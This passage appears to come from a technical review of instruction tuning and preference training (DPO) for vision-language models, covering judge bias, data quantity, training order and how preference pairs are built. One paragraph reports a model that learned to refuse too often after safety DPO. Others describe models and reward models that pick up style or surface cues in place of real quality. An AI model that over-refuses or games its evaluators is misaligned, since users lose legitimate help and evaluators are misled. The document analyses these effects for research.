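Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o grades its own captions more generously than other judges do. Zhao and colleagues' weakest baseline gained 46 points on MM-AlignBench from the new data but only 0.7 on MMMU and 0.6 on AI2D, so its answers became much more popular with almost no measurable improvement in knowledge or perception.

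VisionArena's experiment has the same weakness. WildVision-Bench uses GPT-4o as its judge, and four versions of GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers. The model trained on VisionArena-Chat scored 9.7 points higher than Meta's version on WildVision-Bench but 7.7 points lower on MMMU. It may have learned to write answers that people find more helpful, or answers that resemble GPT-4o's own.

Gains on tests with fixed answers are evidence against a purely stylistic explanation, since style doesn't affect the score. With OmniAlign-V, the 32-billion-parameter model improved by 5.5 points on MMMU and 2.1 on AI2D. The MMMU gain is a little over two standard errors on the test's 900 validation questions. But the judge could still be biased even if the model's knowledge improved. Some of the AI2D gain could also come from practice, because OmniAlign-V includes 8,000 questions about textbook diagrams.

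GPT-4o judged both preference benchmarks, so a general bias toward its own style should have raised both scores substantially. But the smaller LLaVA-NeXT gained far less on WildVision-Bench than on MM-AlignBench. The resemblance between MM-AlignBench and the training data explains this difference better than a general bias does, although the model may also imitate GPT-4o most closely on the kinds of questions it was trained on.

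GPT-4o does not always rank its own answers first, either. On MM-AlignBench, it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a win rate of 84.9% and its own answers 81.3%. The difference is within sampling error, but a judge that overwhelmingly preferred its own text would be unlikely to produce this order.

Other models also revised many of OmniAlign-V's answers, which probably weakens their resemblance to the judge's own text by an unknown amount.

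### Separating quality from resemblance

Two experiments changed the writer while keeping the material fixed. In Deitke and colleagues' caption test, human judges saw no clear difference between a model trained on GPT-4o's captions and one trained on human captions. This test changed only the captions, and the answers to questions in the training data stayed the same. In Jing and colleagues' rewriting test, Vicuna's versions of the same answers helped a Vicuna-based model more than Qwen-7B's did. But Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so its text may also have been closer to the style that the GPT-4 judge rated highly.

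A direct test needs two teachers and two judges. Teachers $A$ and $B$ would answer the same questions about the same images, with similar limits on length and formatting. Researchers would train one student on each set of answers, then have both $A$ and $B$ judge both students against the same reference answers. If $S_{AB}$ is the win rate of the student of $A$ when $B$ is the judge, the average advantage from matching the judge is

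$$b = \frac{1}{2}\left[(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) - (S_{AB} - S_{BB})\right]$$

Suppose judge $A$ gives its own student 50% and the other student 42%, while judge $B$ gives the same students 44% and 48%. Then $b = \frac{1}{2}[8 - (-4)] = 6$ points. The real lead of $A$'s student is the average of the two judges' differences, $\frac{1}{2}[8 + (-4)] = 2$ points. An experimenter who used only judge $A$ would have reported a lead of 8 points.

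With 500 test questions, $b$ would have a standard error of about 2 points if the four win rates are independent. The test could then detect a bias of 6 points, but could not reliably detect one of 2. It would also miss any preference that both judges share, such as one for long, formatted answers, so human voters should compare the same students too.

Another check requires no training. Zhao and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could have a judge from another developer compare the answers again. Gemini would suit this better than Claude, because MM-AlignBench's reference answers come from Claude 3 Sonnet and a Claude judge might be biased toward them. If most of OmniAlign-V's gain on MM-AlignBench remained, GPT-4o's bias toward its own style could not be the main cause.

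## How much data, in what order, and with which preference training

Xu and colleagues raised the LLaVA-Bench score of their terse model, Vision-Flan Base, from 38.5 to 78.3 by training it for another 128 steps on 1,000 GPT-4-written samples drawn at random from LLaVA-Instruct. LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, which were trained on all 158,000 LLaVA-Instruct samples, score about 71.

### What a thousand samples changed

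Each of the 128 steps used 64 samples, so the model trained on the 1,000 samples about eight times, for a total of roughly 8,200 training examples, compared with 1.66 million in the first stage. Xu and colleagues call the resulting model Vision-Flan Chat.

| Test | Vision-Flan Base | Vision-Flan Chat | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 38.5 | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| MM-Vet | 33.4 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
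| MMBench | 69.8 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| MME | 1537.8 | 1490.6 | 1531.3 |
| MMMU | 34.4 | 34.3 | 33.6 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Simple image classification | 87.2 | 84.0 | 73.3 |

The model lost little capability. Xu and colleagues attribute its lower MMBench and MME scores to hallucination and bias in the GPT-4 data. But its score did not fall on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are absent from the image, so that explanation fits poorly. The model may instead have become slightly less likely to answer in the format that MMBench and MME require.

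The second stage probably restored Vicuna's earlier tendency to write full replies more than it taught the model something new. Vicuna, Vision-Flan's language model, could already write such replies before it trained on any images. When Xu and colleagues put the connector from before tuning back into Vision-Flan Chat, it still scored 73.8 on LLaVA-Bench, so most of the change is in the language model's weights.

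Xu and colleagues also varied the number of GPT-4 samples from 100 to 158,000. The LLaVA-Bench score peaked at 1,000 samples and then declined. They saw a similar trend when they started from a checkpoint without Vision-Flan training. The paper plots the curves without listing their values, but LLaVA's score of 70.8 with the full dataset suggests a decline of around 7 points. Part of that decline may be chance, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

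More GPT-4 samples also made the models answer "yes" more often, even to questions about objects that were not in the picture. LLaVA-Instruct has few examples in which the answer contradicts the question, so longer training on it plausibly strengthens this bias. On MME, the checkpoint without Vision-Flan training improved with the first 100 samples but did not improve further with the rest.

### One stage or two

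Most developers mix all their instruction data into one training stage. Xu and colleagues tried this too, adding either 1,000 or 158,000 GPT-4 samples to Vision-Flan. The shares in the table are calculated from the dataset sizes.

| GPT-4 samples | Share of the stage | LLaVA-Bench | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, mixed in | 0.06% | 52.7 | 1364.0 | 36.6 |
| 158,000, mixed in | 8.7% | 63.9 | 1317.9 | 36.8 |
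| 1,000, in a second stage | 100% | 78.3 | 1490.6 | 38.0 |

A toy model shows why the order could matter so much. Let $s$ be the model's tendency to write full answers, and suppose that each training step moves it a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the share $q$ of full answers in the current batch. After $k$ steps,

$$s_k = q + (s_0 - q)(1 - \eta)^k$$

In a mixed stage, $s$ settles near $q$, which is almost zero with 1,000 GPT-4 samples. In a second stage with only full answers, $q$ is 1. If $s$ starts at zero and $\eta = 0.03$, it reaches 0.98 in 128 steps. The data the model trained on last has most of the influence, as in the continual-tuning experiment, where descriptions became shorter after a round of VQA-v2.

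The toy model underestimates the mixed runs, though. One sample in 1,665 raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 14 points. The vision-language model evidently distinguishes GPT-4's conversational questions from academic ones, and LLaVA-Bench's questions resemble the conversational ones.

The eight passes over the data do not explain the advantage of two stages. The run that mixed in 158,000 samples trained on far more GPT-4 answers than the second stage did but still scored 14 points lower.

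Judging by the MME scores, the comparison may have a different problem. Mixing in 1,000 samples lowered MME by 174 points from Vision-Flan Base's score, whereas training on the same number in a separate stage lowered it by only 47. Such a small addition should hardly affect a test of recognition. The mixed runs may have differed in some other setting, or single runs may vary a lot. Either would make the 26-point gap on LLaVA-Bench less certain, although it is too large to dismiss.

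### A thousand samples or two hundred thousand

Zhao and colleagues got large gains from much more data by mixing the 205,000 samples of OmniAlign-V into a single training stage. In their ablation, the last 92,000 samples improved results far more than the first 111,000, so the benefit did not level off early.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the other data in a mixed stage dilutes the effect of the samples. OmniAlign-V made up about 22% of Zhao and colleagues' data. In their smaller experiment, fewer open-ended samples had a larger effect because they made up 30% of the mixture. The share of open-ended samples predicts these gains better than the number of samples does. Xu and colleagues' mixed runs are consistent with this, since 1,000 samples were not enough there either.

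The tests also differ in difficulty. Even a language model that had never trained on images did well on LLaVA-Bench. The GPT-4-written answers in LLaVA-1.5's mixture were enough for a good score on LLaVA-Bench, but a model trained on the mixture's successor, LLaVA-Next-778K, won almost no comparisons on MM-AlignBench. Vision-Flan Chat might therefore also do badly on MM-AlignBench, which came out after Xu and colleagues' paper.

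Better teacher models probably explain why more data could help in one case and hurt in the other. GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA-Instruct samples without access to the images, so adding more of them brought errors as well as practice in writing. GPT-4o received the images for OmniAlign-V. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to data from the text-only GPT-4 and leave GPT-4V's data to future work. In the VisionArena experiment, conversations with newer models worked far better than the same number of LLaVA-Instruct samples, which supports this explanation.

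A model may also learn the form of a good answer faster than the knowledge needed to give one, though the evidence for this is weaker. Vision-Flan Chat's MMMU score did not change in the second stage, while OmniAlign-V raised the score for both sizes of LLaVA-NeXT. But if knowledge were the main limit, OmniAlign-V's knowledge and inference questions should have helped most in the ablation, and they helped least.

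A second training stage with OmniAlign-V would test these explanations together. Researchers could take a model already trained on LLaVA-Next-778K and tune it further on 1,000, 10,000 or all 205,000 OmniAlign-V samples. If 1,000 samples brought most of the gain on WildVision-Bench, then the mixed stage needed so many mainly to outweigh short answers. If scores rose steadily up to 205,000 samples, then the samples teach something beyond the form of an answer.

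### Preference training with OmniAlign-V

Zhao and colleagues also used OmniAlign-V's answers as the preferred answers in DPO pairs. They had a LLaVA-NeXT model trained on LLaVA-Next-778K generate several answers to each question, using a high sampling temperature to make them varied. A language model then picked the answer that strayed furthest from the question to be the rejected one.

The table shows win rates before and after DPO. Win rates near 0% or 100% change little even when a model improves a lot, so the table also converts each change into Elo points:

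$$\Delta R = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p_1 / (1 - p_1)}{p_0 / (1 - p_0)}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the win rates before and after.

| Model before DPO | MM-AlignBench | Elo | WildVision-Bench | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-Next-778K | 9.5 → 11.1 | +30 | 30.4 → 35.5 | +40 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, OmniAlign-V mixture | 57.1 → 64.3 | +53 | 29.6 → 41.8 | +93 |
| InternVL2-8B | 31.4 → 64.7 | +241 | 48.6 → 51.4 | +19 |

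Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPO on open-ended data helps little if a model did not train on such data during instruction tuning. They base this on MM-AlignBench, where DPO added 1.6 points for a model without that earlier training and 7.2 points for a model with it. In Elo terms, the gains are 30 and 53 points, with standard errors of about 51 and 32, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

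WildVision-Bench does not support the strong form of the claim either. The first model's win rate rose by 5.1 points and its reward by 10.8. The reward gain is larger than InternVL2-8B's on the same test, and is about two and a half standard errors if the model's verdicts are spread like those of Llama-3.2-11B on MM-AlignBench. The second model still gained the most, so suitable instruction tuning may make DPO more effective without being required.

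The first model's baselines differ from those in the paper's main results, which adds to the doubt. Measured from the main-results baselines (20.6% and 23.4%), DPO would have lowered the MM-AlignBench score by 9.5 points and raised the WildVision-Bench score by 12.1.

InternVL2-8B's result is hard to use as evidence for the claim because part of its training data is proprietary. Zhao and colleagues infer from the model's improvement that this data included open-ended or long answers. Also, the model gained 33 points on MM-AlignBench but only 2.8 on WildVision-Bench, a gain within sampling error. Much of that difference could be because OmniAlign-V resembles MM-AlignBench.

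A stronger argument for doing instruction tuning before DPO is that LLaVA-NeXT gained much more from the same answers in instruction tuning. Its MM-AlignBench win rate rose by 36.5 points when it was trained to imitate them, compared with 1.6 points when they were the preferred responses in DPO pairs. The baseline is uncertain, but the difference is too large to ignore.

The DPO loss offers a likely reason. It rewards a growing difference between the two answers, and the model can widen the difference without making the preferred answer more probable. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected one by 30. The loss falls from 0.69 to

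$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \cdot (-10 + 30)\big) = 0.13$$

although the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. A model that already writes in the preferred style has less need to learn it from the pairs. One that answers tersely can learn to avoid its worst answers and still not write good ones.

DPO also helped the 32-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, which had trained on the OmniAlign-V mixture. Its win rate on MM-AlignBench rose from 62.3% to 74.2%, nearly three standard errors, and passed Qwen2-VL-72B's 61.5%. (The paper's text gives 72.6%, but the counts of verdicts match the higher figure.)

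### What the pairs teach

InternVL2-8B-MPO, a version of InternVL2-8B with different preference training, wins 40.1% of its comparisons on MM-AlignBench, while Zhao and colleagues' version wins 64.7%. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding* (2025) explains that MPO is meant to improve reasoning. For questions with a known answer, it pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. Preference training improves the quality that separates the better response from the worse one in each pair, so a model can learn to reason better without writing answers that a judge likes much more.

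*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) compared three public preference datasets by training LLaVA-1.6-7B on each with DPO. VLFeedback relies on GPT-4V's ratings. In POVID, GPT-4V inserted errors into good answers to create the rejected ones. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes, and the original answer became the rejected one.

| Pairs | Number | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
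| None | 0 | 80.9 | 86.4 |
| VLFeedback | 80,000 | 90.6 | 81.8 |
| VLFeedback | 5,000 | 83.1 | 86.3 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 78.1 | 88.1 |
| POVID | 5,000 | 81.9 | 88.2 |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | 70.6 | 83.9 |
| RLHF-V | 5,000 | 72.1 | 84.4 |

VLFeedback, the only one of these sets built to rank general helpfulness, gave the highest LLaVA-Bench score. Adding more pairs helped, unlike adding more GPT-4 samples in Vision-Flan's second stage, but the model again made more errors about absent objects. RLHF-V, which has the most direct human input, lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by about 10 points. Its pairs reward accuracy, and the tuned model's captions mentioned fewer of the objects in each picture, so the model may have learned to avoid mistakes by writing less.

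Reward models trained on these pairs can learn the wrong distinction. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* reports that a reward model based on LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained on POVID identified the preferred answer in 99% of held-out POVID pairs, but in only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. When trained on RLHF-V instead, it got 12% of POVID pairs right. Guessing would give 50%. Each reward model probably learned to recognise unedited text, which is always the preferred answer in POVID and always the rejected one in RLHF-V. A reward model trained on VLFeedback did at least slightly better than chance on both.

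The study then took 5,000 VLFeedback samples and changed one part of the pairs at a time. One change replaced the lower-ranked answers with copies of the preferred answer into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. The two answers in such a pair have nearly the same style and length, so they differ mainly in the errors. This change raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 83.1 to 86.7 but lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.2 to 38.0.

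Using only questions that the model had already seen in instruction tuning made no difference on LLaVA-Bench (86.6). With those questions, the score was 86.8 when the preferred answers came from GPT-4V and 88.6 when they came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained. All three scores are within the noise of a 60-question test, so a strong teacher seems less important for preference pairs than for instruction tuning, at least when the rejected answer is a corrupted copy. But GPT-4V had ranked these LLaVA answers best among several candidates, so they were not typical of the weaker model.

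The model can write the rejected answers itself, without a teacher. In a method the study calls BDHS, the model rewrites the ends of sentences in a good answer while about 99% of the image is hidden, filling the gaps with plausible guesses. The result becomes the rejected answer. With 5,000 such pairs, the LLaVA-Bench score rose to 86.3 and the POPE score to 88.8.

Preference pairs can also come from the model's current answers during training, with a larger model as the judge. Trained with this "online" DPO on RLHF-V's questions, LLaVA-1.6 scored 79.7 on LLaVA-Bench, against 70.6 with the original pairs. The original pairs came from other models, which may make different mistakes from LLaVA-1.6.

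*Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* tries to keep style out of the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Its verifier, a vision-language model, accepts an answer only if it implies the reference answer, omits no critical detail, contradicts nothing and follows the instruction. Any accepted answer can be paired with any rejected one, which produced 89,000 pairs. Because an earlier step adds evidence to answers, such as expanding "Yes" into a sentence that says where the cat is, accepted answers may still be longer on average.

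Researchers have also changed the loss to correct weaknesses in the pairs. *mDPO* (2024) addresses the risk that a model learns to prefer one text over another without using the picture. It adds pairs in which the question $x$ and the answer $y_w$ stay the same and only the image changes, from the right one $I_w$ to a less suitable one $I_l$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I_w, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I_w, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I_l, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I_l, x)}\right)$$

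The model can reduce this term only by making the answer depend on the image. *mDPO* also adds a term that discourages training from lowering the probability of the preferred answer, which was the problem in the numerical example above.

### Easy and hard pairs

The difficulty of the preference pairs also matters. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 180,000 pairs and tracked how well it separated the two answers in held-out pairs of varying difficulty. The model kept widening the gap on easy pairs but made less progress on hard ones. Ordinary DPO reduced hallucination but lowered scores on general tests, which they attribute to overfitting to the easy pairs.

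Their remedy multiplies the difference $\Delta$ between the two answers' implicit rewards by a factor $\hat\beta$ between 1 and 2, with higher values for easier pairs. The size of the push that a pair gives the model is then

$$w = \hat\beta \, \sigma(-\hat\beta \Delta)$$

At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, so an easy pair with $\hat\beta = 2$ has twice the weight in the gradient of a difficult one with $\hat\beta = 1$. Once $\Delta$ exceeds about 0.9, the difficult pair has more weight, and at $\Delta = 2$ the easy pair has less than a third as much. The method therefore lets the model learn easy pairs quickly and then reduces their influence.

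By this reasoning, OmniAlign-V's preference data could be better, because using the worst of several answers as the rejected one makes most pairs easy. Zhao and colleagues wanted a clear contrast between the two answers. Their results show that easy pairs can work, but they report no run with closer pairs. Qiu and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce hallucination, so their results do not settle whether harder pairs would make answers more popular.

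A model can learn things from rejected answers that it can't learn by imitating preferred ones. *RemoteShield* (2026) trained a model for satellite images either on pairs of preferred and rejected answers or on the preferred answers alone. On degraded inputs, accuracy was 64.4% with the pairs and 58.2% with only the preferred answers. The task is very different from open-ended conversation, but this is one of the few comparisons that keep the preferred answers fixed.

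### Preference training on newer models

Recent models leave less room for improvement because their developers have already used preference training or reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applied several methods to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, using the same 39,369 pairs each time, of which 30,000 concerned helpfulness and the rest safety. The table gives scores on WildVision-Bench, judged by GPT-4.1, and the change after training. MM-DPO is the variant of DPO from *MM-RLHF*.

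| Model | Before | DPO | MM-DPO | PrefMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 60.1 | +8.6 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 79.9 | −1.9 | −1.2 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.2 | +1.6 | −0.7 | +2.7 |

DPO clearly helped only the smallest model. If the score behaves like a win rate, differences for the 4B and 8B models have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so those changes could be due to chance. On LLaVA-Bench, DPO lowered the scores of all three models, by 0.3 to 6.7 points. MM-DPO's small losses are little evidence about the human-checked data in *MM-RLHF*, because Zou and colleagues tested only that paper's method.

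PrefMind, Zou and colleagues' own method, trains two copies of the model together. The copies discuss which of two answers people preferred, and when both get it right, one of them tries to improve on the preferred answer. The method produces small gains at every model size. A model's skill at judging pairs of answers was a poor predictor of the quality of its own answers. At the 4B size, two standard reinforcement-learning methods produced better judges than PrefMind but smaller gains in answer quality.

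On SIUO, which tests for risks that arise from combining an image with a text, DPO with the safety pairs raised the smallest model's safety score from 43.1 to 70.7 but lowered its score for effective answers from 49.7 to 26.3, probably because the model learned to refuse too often. Mixing two aims in one set of pairs can therefore make a model better by one standard of preference and worse by another.

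### Recovering lost language ability

Preference training on images can also improve answers to text-only requests, which instruction tuning on simple image questions tends to weaken. The best evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who used preference pairs with constraints on the form of the answer. DPO on these pairs raised text-only IFEval scores by 18 points for LLaVA-NeXT and 12 for Qwen2-VL-7B, more than twice the gains from instruction tuning on the same data.

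It looks as if the pairs restored an ability that visual training had damaged, but they may instead have taught the models to obey constraints better than they could before that training. The paper gives no IFEval scores for the underlying language models, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Obeying explicit rules is also weak evidence that people would enjoy the conversation.

Zhao and colleagues could have tested this more directly by repeating AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard after DPO, but they report neither.

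Preference training can itself cause forgetting, so some developers limit how far it can move the model. *M2-omni* combines DPO with continued instruction tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.3 \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}}$$

The second term is the usual instruction-tuning loss, computed on the preferred answers and on ordinary instruction data. It keeps the preferred answers probable and continues training on earlier tasks. M2-omni also limits the update to about 5% of the language model's parameters by using LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights.
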